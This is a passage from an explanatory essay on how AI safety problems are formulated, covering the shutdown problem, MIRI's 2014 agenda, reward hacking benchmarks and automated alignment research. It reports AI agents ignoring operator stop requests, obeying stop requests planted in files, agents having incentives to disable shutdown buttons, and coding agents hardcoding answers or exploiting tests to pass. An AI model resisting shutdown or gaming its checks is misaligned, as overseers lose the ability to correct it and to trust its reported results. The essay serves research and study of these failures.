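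They then shrank the problem to a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function $U$ that meets five conditions:

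- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent this.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it maximises $U_N$.

Soares and colleagues wanted a small model in which the difficulties of corrigibility would be easy to see. They did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents.

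The obvious combination is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a value of 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, and thinks the two equally likely. If it leaves the button alone, it expects $0.5\times10+0.5\times2=6$. If disabling the button ensures the first case but lowers its expected value to 9, the agent disables the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 12, the agent will try to bring shutdown about, and if it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful to make people press it. Only a value of 10 removes both incentives, and it stops working as soon as the agent's prospects change, for instance because it wins a lottery.

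Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps the two sides balanced automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its first action $a$:

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

In the example, $f=10-2=8$, so the agent gets $2+8=10$ if someone presses the button, the same as if nobody does. Disabling the button would give it only 9, so it doesn't. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer affect $f$, and it does best by shutting down.

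The repair fails to meet the condition about other agents. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. Obedient machinery yields 9.9 if nobody presses the button, and the correction makes the total 9.9 if somebody does. Disobedient machinery yields 10 if nobody presses it. If somebody does, the machinery keeps running and $U_S$ falls to, say, −100, but the correction grows to $10-(-100)=110$, so the total is again 10. The agent therefore chooses disobedient machinery to gain 0.1, because the correction compensates it for any harm that occurs only after a press.

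In a stranger failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could also build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. In general, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has a reason to arrange a press whenever it gets bad news.

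Neither failure is obvious from the formula, and together they make the problem more precise. Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of "what would happen if" might fix the coin case. They thought the machinery case was harder because it reveals a conflict between their conditions. An agent that maximises $U_N$ until someone presses the button will not use any resources to keep its machinery able to shut down. But an agent that must preserve shutdown at any cost might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Someone has to decide how much it should use. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent in charge of a half-finished building, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

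### Restating the problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked only for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He left out requirements about repairing the button, changing the agent's design, and obedience in the systems it builds. This let him prove more general results. Soares and colleagues had assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, while Thornley assumed only weaker conditions, such as that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

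According to the theorems, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents that discriminate between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient they are, the more they will give up now to control the button later. These results are bad news, but they also narrow the search for a solution, because anyone who wants to be sure that an agent leaves the button alone has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. A formulation entry should record negative results this way, listing every assumption so that readers can look for one to drop.

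A year later, Thornley picked one in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). The theorems assume complete preferences, which roughly means that if an agent has no preference between two options, improving one will make the agent prefer it. People's preferences often aren't like this. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none if the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life ends when someone shuts the agent down. He calls this POST. By "no preference" he means that the agent chooses at random.

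With some further conditions, POST leads the agent to ignore how its actions change the probabilities of different lifespans. Suppose again that a short life is worth 2 and a long one 10, and that by giving up 1 at each length the agent can make a button press much less likely, though not impossible. The agent adds up the values at the two lengths without weighting them by probability. Leaving the button alone gives $2+10=12$ and interfering gives $1+9=10$, so it leaves the button alone. It would do the same if a long life were worth 1,000, so the programmers no longer need to keep the two values balanced.

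The building site remains a problem. If obedient machinery takes slightly more resources, POST alone doesn't seem to give the agent any reason to use them. Supporters reply that a POST agent also wouldn't use resources to hide what it builds, so people should be able to notice and intervene. That would help, but people would then have to enforce a condition that Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to meet.

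Researchers can at least test POST, which they could not easily do with many earlier proposals. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agents played many rounds in the same grid without remembering earlier ones, and earned less for a lifespan they had chosen too often. For a coin worth $c$ in round $i$, the reward is

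$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ counts the earlier rounds with the same lifespan, $k$ is the number of available lifespans, $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in that lifespan, and $\lambda$ was 0.9. After ten short lives with two lifespans available, another short life earns about 0.59 of the basic reward and a long one about 1.69. Since the agent can't keep count, it does best by choosing at random.

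On grids they had not seen before, two kinds of agent scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, which was 11 and 18 per cent higher than ordinarily trained agents. On the same grids, they scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality between lifespans. A language model that chose among five written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. The training therefore generalises to some extent, but the new tasks were also small puzzles in which the agent had no way to evade its overseers.

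Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the result is what anyone should want. If an agent can collect 2 coins in a short life or 10 in a long one, a perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 6, although it could get 10 every time. It still receives the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins with the most it could have collected in the lifespan it chose. They acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent that maximised this would prefer longer lives. The performance that Thorstad counts as lost therefore comes largely from the preference that POST is supposed to remove. Settling the argument would require a account of when an agent may legitimately extend its own operation, which neither the 2015 conditions nor Thornley's cover.

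Thorstad also restates the problem, asking only that an agent shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that such a request gives the agent new information, since people rarely make one without a reason. If the agent cares at all about what people want, it may then prefer to stop, much as his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorems don't show that such an agent is hard to build. But Thornley meant POST as a fallback for agents that don't care enough about what people want. Thorstad's argument is relevant to how likely that is, but it doesn't provide a substitute for POST if it happens.

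Researchers disagree even about whether an agent may want to be shut down. Soares and colleagues ruled this out because such an agent might cause harm to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad drops the requirement, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages shutdown when its actions would be catastrophic. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) recommends giving agents shutdown as a goal. An agent that learned to escape human control would then switch itself off, which would warn people how capable it had become. An entry should therefore give the reason for each condition, so that someone who rejects the reason knows which condition to drop.

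### What a test added to the entry

The most recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found a case that the button model had hidden. It inserted requests to stop into records of partly finished tasks and observed how seven current models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm whether a request came from their operator. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks. In the developers' sessions, most of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models treated a warning about running out of budget as a reason to hurry, even though the warning included an instruction to stop immediately.

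In earlier runs without signatures, Qwen ignored 47.5 per cent of stop requests on the command-line tasks and Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also planted stop requests, which a model should ignore, in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ignored only 4 per cent of the genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Without a way to check who was asking, the models that obeyed their operator most reliably also tended to obey the planted requests.

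In the 2015 model, only the programmers' button counts as a command, and the agent always knows whether someone has pressed it. A real agent has to work out who is asking, and a definition of corrigibility has to specify whose requests count. The test shows much less about the other conditions, because a model that stops when asked might still have interfered with the request beforehand if it had been able to, or have built something that would not stop.

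An entry on corrigibility could now read as follows:

> People may need to stop or correct an AI agent that would do better by its own standards if it carried on. The problem is to define what it would take for the agent to accept this. The definition should give an acceptable answer for an agent that can easily disable its shutdown button, one that could benefit from being shut down, one that builds machinery other people may need to stop, one that can build the coin-and-arm device, and one that finds a stop request in a file. An agent can find loopholes in penalties, and making it uncertain about its goals does not protect against mistakes in how it learns them. Utility indifference fails in the machinery and coin-and-arm cases. POST removes the agent's incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, but it does not resolve the machinery case, and people disagree about how serious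 its drawbacks are. Progress would include a rule that handles the machinery case without giving the agent an incentive to influence the button, a proof that no utility function can do this, or evidence that neutrality persists in an agent that could really evade shutdown.

A proof that no utility function works would settle part of the problem, in Hilbert's second sense. Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of $U_N$ and $U_S$ would work, but did not prove it.

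### What became of the 2014 agenda

The shutdown problem came from a longer list. In December 2014 MIRI published Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda meant to lay theoretical foundations before anyone built a superintelligent system. The agenda used chess to explain what such foundations are. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon supplied the concept Poe lacked by describing chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. Searching the whole tree is impossible in practice, but it is hard to explain why a shortcut works without understanding the full search it approximates.

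The agenda's parts on reliable and error-tolerant agents contain eleven named technical problems, nearly all of them formulation problems. Four things can happen to such an entry. People can solve it by giving an answer that meets the requirements it sets, or restate it by replacing it with another question about the same worry. They can dissolve it by showing that it rested on a confusion or that nobody needs the answer. Or they can drop it, which means they stop working on it without having solved, restated or dissolved it.

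In August 2026, the alignment researcher Gunnar Zarncke published his own list of eleven open problems, which is convenient for comparison. Matching entries across twelve years takes some judgement, and his list is only one person's view of the field.

| Entry in the 2014 agenda | What it asked for | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | The prediction problem faced by an agent that is part of the world it predicts | Restated, as embedded agency |
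| Ontology identification | How to find what a goal refers to in a model that describes the world in other terms | Restated, within value learning |
| Theory of counterfactuals; logical counterfactuals | What would have happened if a fixed program had acted differently | Dropped from the 2026 list, apart from a related entry on coordination without communication |
| Impossible possibilities; logical priors | How to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not proved | Solved in part |
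| Vingean reflection; Löbian obstacle | How to trust a smarter successor without predicting everything it will do | Restated, as two problems about successors |
| Corrigibility; utility indifference | How to reason as a system that may be flawed, and switch goals on demand | Restated, as the shutdown problem |
| Domesticity | How to give an agent reason to have little impact | Restated, as avoiding side effects |

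Some of the restating came from the machine learning programme that MIRI began in 2016. Taylor (2016) organised eight research areas around two approaches from the older agenda, specifying values and tolerating errors, and noted that many of the areas already interested machine learning researchers. Domesticity became the question of how to avoid large side effects, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* treats as a problem for systems like current ones. Researchers could then test answers in small experiments, as they later did with shutdown.

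Some entries were much more usable than others. The question in the corrigibility entry was what sort of reasoning could "reflect the fact that an agent is incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways". By itself this gives a reader almost nowhere to start, and most of the useful work went into the button model. The entry on naturalized induction was much more precise. Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal predictor that stands outside its environment, and had specified which environments are possible, how plausible each is beforehand, and how to score the predictor. The open problem was to specify the same three things for a predictor that is a program running inside the environment. Supplying any one of them would have been recognisable progress.

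### Logical uncertainty

The two entries on logical uncertainty are the agenda's best result. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. The agenda's example is a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know where the ball will land, because working it out takes too long. Soares and Fallenstein reported that one group had defined a desirable set of starting probabilities for mathematical sentences, but others had proved that no computer could even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein also said they didn't know which properties to ask for, or which ones were possible.

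In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI answered much of this with logical induction. They imagined a market in mathematical sentences, where a share pays 1 if its sentence is true and the price serves as the probability. They required that no trader with an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market forever priced a sentence and its negation at 0.4 each, a trader could keep buying both for 0.8, get a pair worth 1 each time, and profit without limit. The two prices must therefore approach a total of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other sensible properties from this requirement and gave an algorithm that satisfies it.

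The algorithm is only a partial solution. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold in the long run, not on any particular day. It also provides no way to reason about what would happen if a program did something it won't do, which the entries on counterfactuals need. But in 2014 nobody had written down the market requirement. The list contained a question, the reasons existing answers failed, and an acknowledgment that its standards were unsettled. Within two years someone had proposed a standard and met it, which is about as much as one can expect from a formulation entry.

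MIRI's later history counts against such lists. By 2018 the institute had turned to new research directions, and in 2020 it said these had made much less progress than it had hoped. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement is about timing and doesn't show that the entries were badly chosen. But the agenda had selected its topics partly for tractability, and on the count above, only two of the eleven entries were even partly solved. One commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* had doubted from the start that anyone could develop a useful theory of safe machine intelligence before the capability existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. The history of the shutdown problem somewhat supports this objection, since it took real models to show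 that a definition must specify whose requests count.

None of the eleven entries was clearly dissolved, though if Wentworth is right that MIRI misframed tiling agents, the entries on trusting successors would be partly dissolved. Outsiders can't easily tell whether researchers have dissolved a problem or merely dropped it. Zarncke made a large table of research programmes against open problems and found little work in several columns, including the one on tiling. He pointed out that an empty cell may mean that researchers have neglected the problem, that they no longer need to solve it, or that he made a mistake. Later readers won't have to guess if the people who stop working on an entry add a sentence explaining why.

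### Formalization and relabelling

Zarncke also tried to make his problems precise by reducing each to a proposition that must be true or false. He wrote parts of the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. To test whether an entry was really one problem, he looked for a situation in which only part of it was solved. This led him to divide value learning into the questions of what an agent should value and whom those values concern. He also separated corrigibility from the question of whether the channel people use to correct a system has been captured. These divisions are useful even if the Lean code is not, because someone could solve one part and wrongly claim to have solved the whole.

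His example was debate between AI systems in front of a judge. In his version, a claim consists of simpler claims joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the debaters argue their way down to one that the judge can settle. He proved that the debate reaches the truth if the judge is right about the simple claims. He also gave a case in which one mistake by the judge makes a false claim win.

A critic who read the code objected that the theorem leaves out the reason for having a debate, because a judge who can settle every simple claim can quickly work out the answer without any debaters. The critic also said that the result about mistakes showed little more than that a wrong judge can give a wrong verdict. Another theorem was meant to show that a debate can find the truth while the judge's own correction channel fails, but the critic found only a few inequalities between whole numbers, with variables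 named after debate. Zarncke conceded most of this. He said that his finite version was trivial in the critic's sense, that the name of the last theorem was misleading, and that he had not rederived the original results about debate. He maintained that even a trivial counterexample refutes the claim that debate guarantees truth whatever the judge does. He is right about that, though probably nobody in the field believes the claim.

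One can test for this kind of relabelling by replacing every suggestive word with a letter. If "judge" becomes $J$ and the theorem then shows only that some numbers are larger than others, somebody still has to explain what those numbers measure in an AI system. The equations for the shutdown button do better because, even with the names removed, they describe an agent whose choices depend on probabilities and values, and anyone who accepts that description has to accept the result about the coin. Soares and colleagues discovered the mechanical arm as an unwritten consequence of their definition, as Garrabrant and colleagues discovered that prices must add up to 1. If a definition has no consequences beyond what its author wrote into it, it is probably a new name for the old worry.

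Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, and Zarncke entered the disputed claims, the main links between his problems, as assumptions. One assumption is that any system with "correction integrity" preserves its "correction operator". Lean accepts this whatever the two phrases mean. Zarncke openly called the links hypotheses to check, but a reader who sees that the code compiles could easily think it establishes more than it does.

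A substantial theorem can also rest on a doubtful assumption. Thorstad discusses a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about an agent in a situation it never met in training. They take any reward function under which shutting down is best, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, shutting down is then no longer best. With many such states, most reward functions that fit the training would favour avoiding shutdown, assuming the agent is equally likely to learn any of them. Thorstad rejects that assumption because trained systems carry over what they have learned to similar situations. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He may or may not be right about advanced agents, but Krakovna and Kramár stated the assumption precisely enough for him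 to challenge it, and researchers could study how often trained agents behave as it implies.

Zarncke revised his map later in August after several readers criticized it. His first diagram suggested that an old idea might offer a way around five of the other problems. The idea is to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He had modelled it as a box with no inputs, so nothing else in the diagram could block it. He no longer presents it as a separate route.

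## Writing entries when a method is already accepted

The corrigibility entry had to be long because nobody can yet say what an acceptable answer would look like. When researchers already agree on how to test an answer, an entry can be much more definite. It should name the system to study, the measurement, the baseline to beat and the result that would count as success. It should also explain how that result would reduce the harm people are worried about.

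### The parts of a puzzle

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contains an entry with nearly all of these parts. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot's owners might really care about how happy they would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It could do well on those signals by hiding the dirt.

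Amodei and colleagues turned this worry into a task in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The learner sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but researchers score it on all of them. One suggested test uses an agent that plays Atari games, rarely receives its score directly, and otherwise has to read it off the screen.

The baseline is an ordinary algorithm that ignores every episode without a reward, which generally learns very slowly. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as an agent that sees every reward. These two reference points provide a natural scale. If the baseline scores $S_0$, the fully informed agent scores $S_1$ and a new method scores $S$ after the same amount of training, then the method closes a share

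$$\frac{S-S_0}{S_1-S_0}$$

of the gap. With scores of 200, 1,000 and 800, it closes three quarters. Amodei and colleagues did not say what share would be enough, so readers could agree on the measurement and still disagree about whether someone had solved the problem.

The link to the harm is the weakest part, because an agent that reads an accurate scoreboard has no way to hide dirt. Amodei and colleagues therefore also suggested a version in which the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. Succeeding in that version would be better evidence about the robot, because the agent could have cheated. Authors who write out the link are more likely to notice when an experiment leaves out the behaviour they fear.

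### Lists for experimenters

The 2016 list covered problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. They chose five problems: avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking, supervising systems when good judgements are expensive, exploring safely, and coping with situations that differ from training.

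Some of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were only partly puzzles. For side effects, the paper proposed an environment in which an agent moves a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid, with a new layout every time. But someone has to define a disturbance before the agent can be penalised for causing one. If the penalty is the distance from the starting state, the agent will also resist changes that other people make. Researchers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but an agent that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. Defining a disturbance was therefore still a formulation problem in 2016, even though the experiment was ready.

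Researchers built such environments anyway. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulations that includes one where an agent must reach a place without making an irreversible change. It also reports that inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit the 2016 list with turning philosophical worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda. A list can have that influence even if most of its problems stay open.

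Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, presented four areas "ready for research": robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks. They gave a motivation for each problem, followed by directions that researchers could start on within a few years. They also warned about one simplification that had become very popular. Much of the research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make models withstand deliberate attack, allowed an attacker to change an input only by a small amount $\delta$, with

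$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The left side measures the size of the change, and for images $\varepsilon$ is usually small enough that people would hardly notice the change. This makes an excellent puzzle, because everyone can compare defences at the same $\varepsilon$. But someone trying to get past a malware detector doesn't care whether the malware resembles a harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems help progress, but advised researchers not to focus too heavily on any one of them.

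They also argued that safety methods need to stand the test of time, since experts can miss errors. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw. If a method meets an entry's success criterion when it is published, that is therefore weaker evidence that it works than if it had survived years of attempts to break it.

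In 2022, Hendrycks helped write a companion list that explains how each problem relates to existential risk. The 2021 paper had mostly left this out because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive. The companion covers only problems that suit empirical machine learning and that people can work on without making AI systems more capable in general. Each entry describes the problem, the motivation, current research and what advanced research could look like. It then rates the problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and ends with objections to working on it. Two further sections cover whether more capable systems would solve the problem anyway, and whether solving it would make systems more capable.

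Those two sections affect the choice of measurement. Hendrycks targeted honesty rather than truthfulness. An honest model asserts only what it believes, while a truthful one must also be right. A model that knows more facts would therefore do better on a test of truthfulness without being more honest. One way to guard against this is to include a more capable model with no special safety training among the baselines. If that model does as well as the new method, the test is probably measuring general capability.

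Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) compiled a broad list in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. They gave priority to challenges that were unambiguous, ready for research and relevant to harms from current and forthcoming models. They also included weaknesses in the accepted methods, such as the limits of benchmarks and the leaking of test questions into training data. They gave one heading to the unpredictable ways in which fine-tuning misgeneralises, and emergent misalignment was a striking example about ten months after the list first appeared. But a student who takes on a thesis-sized question still has to design most of the puzzle, including the measurement and when to stop.

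Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is openly a selection. Members of the company's alignment team each described problems they thought important, and the editors sorted them into what they called a "tasting menu". Outsiders can learn what people at one developer want done, but they can't infer much from an omission, which may only mean that nobody on the team wrote about the topic.

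The selection also includes questions that Anthropic calls vague or ill-defined. One asks what would make developers comfortable widely deploying a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. No accepted experiment answers this question, so the stricter criteria of 2016 or 2022 would have excluded it. Developers will still have to answer it in some form.

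### What became of reward hacking

Reward hacking has been unusually well documented since 2016. A system hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one that earns reward for using bleach might pour it down the drain. In one real case, researchers used a genetic algorithm to produce a circuit that keeps time, and got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to become more common as agents and environments became more complex. They suggested experiments with a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be succeeding.

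Programming turned out to be a more natural setting. Developers reward coding agents when software tests pass, and an agent can sometimes pass without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files they could read and edit. On the 145 well-posed problems, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the expected answers into its program 2.1 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex did so 0.7 per cent of the time. On the other nine, where the tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers, Claude Code did this on three and Codex on four. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference suggests that a bad test can provoke the behaviour it is supposed to detect.

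Amodei and colleagues had also proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would alert people if an agent exploited them. They meant these mainly as a safeguard, but researchers now use much the same idea for measurement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) puts known flaws into 21 text games so that researchers can tell whether a model used one. How readily a model cheated in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

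The rates also differ widely between models, from 0 per cent for two of Anthropic's models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues against pooling figures from such different tests. It recommends that every report state what counts as one case, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs the researchers did, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole. An author posing reward hacking as a puzzle could copy these requirements into the entry.

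In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited runs that had passed their tests. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real software, they counted a passed task as a violation if they found evidence that the model had knowingly exploited the test to pass. Among Anthropic's models, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24 per cent for Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for Fable 5, then fell to 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

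Cheating fell from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but Luo and colleagues do not credit this to better alignment, because the runs may have differed in whether a model could reach existing solutions through a project's history or the internet. They also examined only passes, so a task drops out of the comparison if a model stops cheating on it and then fails. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of them. This explains only a little of the fall, because Fable 5 had also cheated on two thirds of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

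Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counted attempted hacks, including those that failed. In an environment with no leaked answers and no network access, nearly every model tested still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui did not test Fable 5.1 or Astra, and an agent can search a computer for innocent reasons, so the counts depend partly on how one interprets the searches. But the result shows that developers can block successful hacks without removing the tendency to attempt them. It also fits a suspicion of Gabor and colleagues, who found less hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

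Researchers have therefore learned to measure reward hacking much better without solving it. Anthropic has also restated part of the problem. It describes a reward signal $R$ that makes systematic errors compared with the true signal $R^*$, and a model capable enough to learn where those errors are. Like a bright student with a less intelligent teacher, the model can then earn high rewards for answers it knows are wrong. The open problem is to use the model's knowledge to build a signal $R'$ that is closer to $R^*$. Researchers can study this in artificial settings where they know $R^*$ and can check $R'$ against it. This version connects reward hacking to the 2016 problem of expensive supervision.

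Of the four possible outcomes for an entry, only "restated" applies here, and only to part of the problem. Anyone reviewing an old list should also record how much the measurements have improved.

### Entries that AI systems can work on

AI agents can also work on an entry that has a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried this with ten failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Several of the ten correspond to entries on the 2021 and 2022 lists. The 2022 companion had reported only a handful of people working on power seeking, but by 2026 the problem had benchmarks that agents could optimise against.

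For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' data. They read one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. On each of three to five benchmarks, their score was the share $c_i$ of the gap they closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean,

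$$C=(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}.$$

If a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.4 but $C$ is zero, so an agent couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. An entry should therefore specify several measurements, and someone should keep at least one hidden. The agents reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. For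 instance, in the runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed less than a third of the gap on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

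This contest was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above their true value. The human group also may not have included the strongest researchers. Comparing the agents with each other is more informative. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, so human guidance about the method added little on these problems.

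In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method. The agents usually cheated by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

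Chen and colleagues say that without benchmarks their agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents working without benchmarks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments, and asked the papers' authors to review its work.

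The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats when they should have changed their approach.

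Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failings when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 did well in Chen's study and badly in this one, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference. Chen's agents found out from a score that a method had failed, while these agents had to judge that for themselves.

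This seems to make formulating problems relatively more valuable. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's model usage and $150 an hour for a human researcher. If agents can search for solutions that cheaply, deciding what to measure becomes the scarcer part of the work. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents in the other study already had a question in words but were bad at deciding what evidence would settle it, which is what turning a question into a puzzle involves.

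The advantage may not last, because AI reviewers already recognise many weaknesses in a study and later agents may learn to act on them. Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, which would automate some of the formulation.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a more lasting reason to keep people involved. It argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated researchers could then make a convincing case that a system is safe while they and the people supervising them miss a systematic error, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. A bad definition of the problem would be especially hard to catch, because every experiment based on it might succeed. For now, the evidence favours putting more human effort into formulating problems, though it comes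 from two studies of models from mid-2026.

### When the score replaces the problem

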